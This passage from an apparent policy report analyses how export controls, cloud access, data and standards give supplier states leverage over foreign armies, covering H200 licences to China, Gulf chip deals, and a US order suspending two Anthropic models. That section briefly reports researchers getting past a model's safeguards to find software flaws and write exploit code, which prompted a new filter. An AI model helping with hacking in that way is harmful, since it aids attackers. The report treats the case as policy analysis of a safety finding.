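This ban is broad on paper, and it gives BIS grounds to punish an exporter who knowingly supplies an army. But it relies on BIS's lists and definitions. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies", so a company can be on that list and still receive H200s. The ban also covers only the licensed chips. A Chinese cloud company can move its shopping and gaming customers onto H200s and rent the freed Huawei chips to the army, which gives the army more computing power without breaking any condition.

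**Customer screening and remote users.** Many of the likely buyers rent out computing power, so the rule covers the chips' users as well as their owner. The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer screens its customers and list any intended remote users that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give military users access to those models.

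These clauses go further than most export conditions because they cover models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. They would be very hard to comply with. For example, Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on H200s, because Alibaba cannot identify everyone who will download the model, and the Chinese army could be among them.

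The exporter must describe how the buyer physically secures the building, but the rule sets no minimum standard. The description might reveal that a buyer is careless, but it cannot stop the Chinese government from demanding access to the buildings, all of which are under its authority.

**Laboratory testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory may test a sample that it chooses, and it must have no financial stake in the sale. The testing protects well against an exporter labeling a B200 as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chip.

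The test also has a fiscal purpose. Covington (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States to be tested and would presumably be subject to a new 25% import tariff. Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States and BIS would still presume denial for shipments from Taiwan.

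The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign offices more strictly than its headquarters. Alibaba's application to buy chips for a data centre in China would get case-by-case review, but an application for its data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it requires licences for subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether some subsidiaries had been able to buy newer Nvidia chips without a licence for 18 months.

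Nvidia or AMD makes nearly all these certifications, though several describe the conduct of a Chinese buyer and its customers. The exporter mostly passes on what the buyer has told it. BIS commits to confirming "relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

### Licensed, shipped and stored in Hong Kong

BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export-control statute to publish its records on AI chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smugglers.

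The United States approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The overlap shows that two American departments apply different tests to the same firms, though a place on the list does not show that a company would use these particular chips for the army.

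Officials may not have examined every application closely. Three unnamed people told the technology outlet The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved, mainly because the Chinese government wants its companies to rely less on American technology. Covington noted in January that the government had reportedly told several companies it would block H200 imports except in special cases, such as university research. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first significant deliveries came in August under China's own import licences. Even then, the government required companies to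 keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion divided among that many chips is $4,000 each, and H200s normally sell for several times that. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia has not recorded most of those chips as sales.

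The H200 rule has therefore barely been tested as a way to control how buyers behave. Its conditions bind only companies that take the chips, and Beijing kept most of them from doing so. The Chinese government acts as though *L*, the loss from going without H200s in the earlier calculation, were small enough to bear, though its companies may well disagree.

### The Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals

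The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are American clients, and both want far more computing power than they have. If Washington were to ask any buyer for promises about military conduct, they would be likely candidates.

The Biden administration had planned a single system for almost every country. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, buy chips almost freely. It would have kept the ban on China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country, including the Gulf states, would have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H200 chips at 15,800 TPP each. Data-centre companies could have bought beyond the quota if they met American security standards. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which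 no earlier American export rule had done.

These conditions concerned where chips and models could go, in what numbers and under what protection. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. According to Covington, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS stopped enforcing it outside certain groups of restricted countries. The Gulf states are in one of those groups, so exports to them still need licences. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, in a rule that also covers remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

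Separate deals replaced the quotas. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced an AI partnership with the Emirates, built around a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

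The public description of the agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in November 2025 is vaguer. The White House said the agreement would give the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. That month the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. The department did not specify these requirements in its announcement.

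| Term | China (H200 rule) | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | H200 class | Nvidia GB300, two generations of product newer | Nvidia GB300 |
| Quantity | Half of US shipments of the same model | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025 approval) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain (November 2025 approval) |
| Security and diversion | Customer screening, lists of remote users, limits on transferring models | Safeguards against diversion; security and reporting requirements | Protection from foreign influence; security and reporting requirements |
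| Armed forces as users | Barred | Nothing in the 2025 announcements | Nothing in the 2025 announcements |
| How armed forces use AI | Nothing | Nothing in the 2025 announcements | Nothing in the 2025 announcements |

None of these published terms covers how armed forces use the chips. The United States has no reason to set such terms for China's military, because it bars that military from having the chips. Such terms could matter in the Gulf, but the 2025 announcements contain nothing that would prevent the Emirati armed forces from running a targeting model on G42's chips, or that addresses human approval or the protection of civilians if they did. The American concern visible in the announcements is that China might obtain the technology.

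The licences themselves could include an unpublished condition on how Gulf armies use AI, though neither government has given any sign of one. The public usually cannot see licence applications or the conditions attached to approvals. Senior members of the responsible congressional committees can demand to see them, as the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks explained when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for records on chip sales to China.

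### What allied governments can require

The United States can set conditions on a chip made almost anywhere. Its allies have narrower powers, even where they supply something nobody else can.

Most allied export law grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, whose members agree on a common list of goods to control. Every member, including Russia, must consent to each addition, and adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out action against any particular state. A government that wants to control chipmaking machines bound for China therefore has to rely on national law.

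Several states have used their own laws to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, a member state can require export licences for goods outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this article in June 2023 to control advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls the same year under a 1949 foreign-trade law, though without a presumption that licences would be denied. Both governments announced their plans in March, but Japan's controls began only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese firms stockpiled equipment in the meantime. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months a year earlier, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

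The table compares the main powers, largely as CSIS described them in early 2025.

| Government | Can it add goods to its own control list? | Can it bar named buyers? | Which uses can it control for unlisted goods? | Does its law follow foreign-made goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses, advanced chipmaking | Yes |
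| Netherlands and other EU states | Yes, under Article 9 | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction; military uses in embargoed countries; possibly others | No close equivalent |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | No close equivalent |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | No close equivalent |
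| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | No close equivalent |
| China | Yes | Yes | Anything that endangers its security or interests | Yes |

In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control entity list. Before that, CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. South Korea and Taiwan also have laws, separate from their export controls, that stop their own firms from moving sensitive chip technology to China.

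The EU's clause on military use provides only a narrow basis for setting conditions on foreign armies. Article 4 of the 2021 regulation lets a government demand a licence for unlisted goods that are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The United States, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are under no EU arms embargo, so the clause does not apply to them. Whether it applies to China is open to argument, because the EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and the regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the EU's Council or certain other bodies.

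The clause also defines military use more narrowly than American law does. Its definition covers components that go into military equipment, tools for developing, producing or maintaining such equipment, and unfinished products for factories that make it. An ordinary server that staff officers use to rank targets arguably fits none of these categories, although the officers' work is plainly military.

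European governments have more discretion over goods already on a control list, such as ASML's most advanced machines. These need a licence whatever the buyer intends, and the licensing authority can ask the buyer for a signed statement of end use. The human-rights ground in Article 9 might support a condition about how an army treats civilians, but the Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment contain no such condition.

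Any such condition would have to hold through four transactions to affect military use. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company, and the cloud company serves an army. The Dutch government can license the first sale, but it has no foreign direct product rule that would let it control the other three transactions.

Companies can also move production beyond the reach of a national rule. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by legally shifting production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, and the Korean factories kept their supply.

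## Conditions on cloud computing, hosted models and data

A supplier can cut off a cloud service while the customer is using it, because the service runs on the supplier's own equipment, but after selling a product it can only withhold future orders. Canada could not switch off the cameras already flying on drones over Nagorno-Karabakh. If the drones had relied on a Canadian cloud service instead, Canada could have cut them off within hours.

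Cloud customers rent chips in the supplier's data centre. Users of a hosted model send questions to a model on the supplier's machines and get back answers, without holding the weights. In both cases the supplier can monitor, change or end the service after the customer starts using it. The supplier knows at least how many chips a customer is using and when. It can quickly replace a model or add a filter, and can close the account.

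An embargo can immediately cut off an army's access to all the chips it rents, while an army that owns its chips loses little at first and more as they age and break. How much an army loses depends largely on where the model or the data is physically stored, as the table shows.

| What the army obtains | Can the supplier see how the army uses it? | Can the supplier change it? | Can the supplier end it? |
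|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the army's own building | No | Rarely | No, but it can refuse repairs and new orders |
| Rented chips in the supplier's data centre | Amounts and times; contents only if the contract and encryption allow | Yes | Yes |
| A hosted model | Often the questions and answers too | Yes | Yes |
| A model installed on the army's isolated network | Very little | Only if the army accepts an update | Not easily |
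| A copy of a data set | No | No | No |
| A regular supply of new data | It knows what the army orders | Yes | Yes, but the army keeps the old data |

Armies also know that a supplier can cut off their access, and a careful army will keep its most sensitive work off the ordinary commercial cloud or spread it over several suppliers. The customers most exposed to a cut-off are therefore often those who did not expect it.

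### The remote-access rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it. A Chinese company that was barred from buying an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

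A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Oddly, BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

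The rule still works by controlling chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. This includes a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary, but apparently not a Singapore start-up with Chinese founders and no Chinese parent.

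"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as its successor, the H200, at about 15,800, so a data centre would reach the threshold with roughly 760 of either chip. With the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it would need about 333.

A stock of 760 chips is modest for training. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the 2024 model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. One or two eight-chip servers can hold a copy of a large model, and 760 chips would fill 95 such servers. A foreign headquarters could therefore run an assistant for its targeting staff with well under the threshold number of chips. BIS's separate restrictions on supplying military users might still apply, but only if someone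 in the supply chain knew who the customer was.

Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Those 700 chips total 11.06 million TPP, which is under the limit. The Shenzhen company then rents another 100 at the operator's site in Singapore. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If the two sites meet that definition, the total is 12.64 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

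The operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved, because the rule also covers a change of use after export. It would still need one if it had bought the chips second-hand, since the rule applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. The operator also could not rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of controlled American parts.

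It is less clear whether the limit applies to all customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describe computing provided to "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to a single entity. Under the first reading, 20 small Chinese customers with 40 chips each would together exceed the limit, although none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster advise companies to raise the counting method with BIS during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

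Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a data centre that will need new chips every few years, and it puts pressure on the operator in the same way that a chip embargo puts pressure on an army.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also distinguishes between customers through two exemptions. One covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose which product or video to show next. The other frees American-headquartered companies from the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, provided they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could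 face import restrictions or new licence requirements of their own.

Most of this is an end-user condition, which depends on where the customer has its headquarters. The exemption for recommendation systems depends instead on what the chips are computing. Someone has to check that a Chinese video company is really using them to rank videos, but cloud operators often promise their customers not to look at what they run.

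The November rule also abolished the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights. BIS had never enforced the category, so removing it changed little in practice, but the United States now has no standing export control written specifically for frontier models. Five months earlier, however, the government had restricted two frontier models without using that category.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

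Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to a person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

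Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of this, and on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. This included foreigners inside the United States, such as Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export") even if nothing crosses a border. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

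Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model.

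Reuters reported that the official reason given in the letter was fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and only cited laws about technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence. Either way, the order responded to the risk of a few hostile users by cutting off every user. A supplier can limit a condition on a hosted model to certain users only to the extent that it can identify them.

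The order's legal basis is doubtful. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department was using a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the first time. Other specialists pointed out that users of a hosted model do not receive the model, and that export regulations did not cover remote access. This was BIS's own position on software, as the Wiley account shows. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the order as extending laws on transferring technology to merely using it.

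The department regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter was the first to cover every foreign national worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The guide also warns companies that the order could apply to them if their own software, such as a sales tool or coding program, automatically passes a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

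Critics suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ball found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic because it kept describing its product as dangerous. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

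### The terms for lifting it

The government relaxed the order in two steps. The first, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

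On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Fable is Back*, the commentator Alberto argues that the words "future models" turned a dispute about one flaw into an open-ended arrangement. That reading seems right, although the published excerpts do not define the protocols.

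Anthropic also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

The security benefit was probably small. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this result, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed with the company that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

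The episode is still an unusually clear example of leverage. The government withheld permission to supply a product, stated its demands, got most of the known ones met within 18 days, and then restored the permission. In the earlier notation, Anthropic's loss *L* was very large (it had just filed to sell shares to the public), the cost *C* of extra testing and a stricter filter was bearable, and it could see from the partial relaxation on 26 June that cooperation brought rewards. However, the pressure fell on an American company, and no foreign army or government changed its behaviour.

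The new filter matters more for military use than the order does. Anthropic changed what the model would do for every user of Fable 5, in the United States and abroad, without customers having to agree or install anything. A supplier could in principle use the same method to put an operational guardrail into a hosted military model, for example by making it refuse to rank targets unless an officer had first confirmed each one. A chip exporter has no comparable method. But the guardrail would apply only to that model, so officers could still get a ranking from another model or make their own list.

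### Voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. Accounts differ on whether it requires developers to give the government access to their models before release or only invites them to. Sobhan describes a voluntary framework, under which companies offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic's behaviour fits that description. It listed early government access among its own commitments at the end of June and proposed to work towards a "voluntary" industry standard, which would be strange if the order obliged everyone to take part.

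Even if the framework is voluntary, a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's best model will hesitate to decline. That same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". An American developer can thus face conditions on serving foreign customers even without a binding rule on pre-release testing.

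### Allies discover the switch

The shutdown came three days before G7 leaders met in France. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology "but never really felt" it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, described the shutdown as the long-feared "kill switch" becoming real. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder.

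The law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) thinks the comparison is wrong. He argues that nobody should read the incident as a deliberate kill switch against Europe, and points out that Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers. The known facts support him on intent, since the order did not single out Europe and European governments received no demand they could have met to get the models back. In this report's terms, the United States exercised no leverage over them.

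Intent matters less to a European defence ministry deciding what to build its systems on, because it now knows that an American official can remove a model on a Friday evening over a problem unrelated to Europe. That knowledge lowers *q*, the chance that a customer who behaves well will keep its supply, and a supplier that cuts off allies by accident gains nothing in return for the trust it loses. The delays to G42's chips also lowered *q* in the Emirates.

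European governments already had plans to depend less on the United States before the shutdown. On 3 June, the Commission had published a package on technological sovereignty covering cloud computing, AI and chips. The shutdown gave the package's supporters a good example. The Decoder found European researchers divided over what to do. Some wanted large joint investments in European models. Others thought Europe could not catch up because it lacks big data centres and the power stations to run them, so it should protect its access through contracts and trade policy.

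Diplomats told Reuters that leaders at the summit discussed a third option, giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Such a list would protect allies from another such accident. Washington could also withdraw this privilege from one ally at a time, an option it lacked in June.

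Chinese models give armies another way to avoid depending on American ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and notes that American export controls cannot restrict them. Many of these models have downloadable weights, so an army could run one on its own isolated network, where neither Beijing nor Washington could switch it off. NATO armies would worry about hidden flaws in a Chinese model and would probably avoid using it for targeting. Armies elsewhere may be more willing to use one, and those that are would lose less if the United States cut off their access to American models.

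### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In June the company carried out a government order. Microsoft's decision in September 2025 was its own and concerned a military customer.

The previous month, The Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Most of the recordings were in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the material had helped the military choose bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review.

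On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith added that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not opened the customer's files, to respect its privacy. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

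So Microsoft could see enough to act, but it investigated only after reporting by journalists with sources inside the unit. Earlier that year, it had said it had found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza, while admitting that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

The pressure came from reporters, from investors, and from employees who had protested for months. Neither the American nor the Dutch government ordered the withdrawal. For a supplier state that wants to restrict how a foreign army uses the cloud, the case shows that the technical means exist and that a company can apply them to a single unit without cutting off a whole country.

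Microsoft's action had limited effect on the unit. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. Storage is easy to replace because several companies sell much the same service. Microsoft enforced its rule on its own servers, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

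### A contract written to prevent withdrawal

Israel had prepared for this kind of problem. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that serves government ministries and the armed forces. In October 2025 the same three news organisations, citing what they described as leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, reported that the contract bars the two companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' own terms. A company that imposed such limits would reportedly face financial penalties and legal action.

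Under another reported term, if a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the disclosure secret, the company would have to alert Israel by paying it a small sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the court's country. An order from the United States, whose code is +1, would require a payment of 1,000 shekels. Google and Amazon have denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on restricting use.

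If the reports are accurate, Israel used its position as a large customer to lower *p*, the chance that a supplier cuts it off. It did this before it depended on the service, while Google and Amazon were still competing for the contract. A customer that asks for such a clause after moving all its data has much less bargaining power.

The clause would bind the companies but not the American government. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, Google would have to obey and then argue with Israel about the penalties. A Nimbus-style contract takes the decision away from the company's managers, and from the employees and journalists who influence them, and leaves it with Washington. That is a good arrangement for an ally confident of American support, but a poor one for a government that trusts Google more than it trusts the president.

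### Images and battlefield data

Data is hard to withhold once it has been shared, because anyone with a copy can keep using it and can usually make more copies. A supplier's power therefore comes from new data, particularly where old data loses its value quickly. A satellite image of an airfield can be useless for targeting within hours, but it may remain useful for years in training a program to recognise aircraft.

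The White House's request to Planet Labs during the Iran war had legal powers behind it. American companies need a Commerce Department licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can order them to limit what they collect or sell when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control. Governments have usually preferred gentler methods. In 2001, for example, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of Afghanistan.

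Planet's decision also affected journalists and aid groups who wanted to see what the bombing had done. It amounted to denial because customers could do nothing to regain access to the images. European and Chinese companies also sell satellite images, which limits what any American restriction can hide from a government that can pay for them.

In March 2025 the United States used images more directly as leverage. It suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, along with military aid, after a public quarrel between the two presidents. It also blocked Ukraine's accounts on a US government service that supplied Maxar satellite images. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States said the same day that it would resume aid and intelligence sharing. Nobody can say how much the images contributed, because weapons stopped at the same time and Ukraine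 had its own reasons to appear willing to make peace. Still, the United States changed Ukraine's position within about a week by withholding things Ukraine could not quickly replace.

Ukraine also supplies data. Years of drone warfare have left it with millions of labelled video frames from combat, which no other Western partner can match. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies and their companies could use this data to train AI for drones, working through a Ukrainian platform without direct access to the sensitive databases behind it. In return, Ukraine expected to receive better autonomous systems sooner.

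This arrangement makes data more like a service. A partner that trains a model on Ukraine's platform leaves with only the model, not with files it could keep and copy, so it has to come back for newer data. It may need to do so often, because both sides keep changing their drones and camouflage.

The terms Ukraine announced covered secrecy and mutual benefit, but did not make access depend on how a partner's army would later use the trained model. Ukraine could also ask partners to promise that the model will not guide a weapon without a person's approval. But it needs those partners' weapons and money to survive, and it is developing this kind of autonomy for its own drones. Ukraine also could not monitor the model or switch it off once a partner had installed it on its drones.

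## Shared technical standards as terms of access

Allies that share battlefield data, as Ukraine now does, also need systems that can read it. An interoperability standard is an agreed technical specification that lets different forces' systems work together. A standard might specify that a drone reports its height in metres above sea level, in the fourth field of the message. If a British drone sends its height in feet and a German command post reads the number as metres, the map shows the drone at more than three times its true height.

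Governments can put the same requirement in several kinds of document, and the consequences of ignoring it depend on which kind they use. The table illustrates this with an invented rule about keeping records of an AI system's recommendations.

| Document | What it might contain | Who has to follow it | What happens to those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The army must record every AI recommendation | One country's army | Courts or parliament can intervene |
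| Licence condition | The buyer gets chips only if it keeps such records | One exporter and its buyer | The supplier state can punish the exporter or refuse more chips |
| Statement of principles | AI should be traceable | Governments that endorsed it | Criticism, usually |
| Interoperability standard | Each record has nine fields in a fixed order | Anyone who wants to exchange records | Other forces' systems cannot read their records |

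Engineers can build a system to a standard and test the result, which is hard to do with a principle such as traceability. However, armies do not face fines for ignoring standards.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

An army that ignores a standard risks exclusion, sometimes without anyone deciding to exclude it. For example, a command post that cannot read a drone's messages cannot use the drone. In the earlier arithmetic of threats, *p* was the chance of losing access after refusing a demand, and *q* the chance of keeping it after complying. For a message format both are close to 1, because the software works with the right format and fails with the wrong one, regardless of relations between the two governments. This makes the risk of exclusion more believable than most threats to cut off chips, and an army should be willing to give up nearly the full value of the connection to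 keep it.

Joining a shared network usually takes formal approval as well. Before a system can run on infrastructure that NATO controls, a designated authority must accredit it, certifying that it meets the alliance's security requirements. Mykolas Romeris University (2026) contrasts accreditation with the EU's checks on products for its market. A company selling the same system to civilians and to NATO has to pass both. There may soon be fewer networks to join. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) describes an American plan, announced in September 2025, to merge 17 military networks into one for communicating with allies. Whoever sets the entry requirements for that network will decide what every ally must meet to use it.

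Contracts provide a third route. In July 2026 NATO's members announced they would invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone systems over five years. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, the plan includes a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". A manufacturer can skip the tests and look for buyers elsewhere, but it would give up a very large group of customers.

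The first kind of pressure works only for things the machines need. A server needs coordinates to plot a target, but it can do so without an officer's approval. To enforce a requirement for human approval, a government has to decide to shut out an ally that skips it, perhaps during a war. *p* then depends on whether the ally believes the government would do that.

### How NATO makes a standard

A NATO standard normally consists of a technical text and a cover document, which is either a standardization agreement (STANAG) or a recommendation (STANREC), according to the NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards* (2020). In a STANAG, member countries agree to implement the standard. NATO has issued more than 1,200 STANAGs, including one on emergency markings for aircraft.

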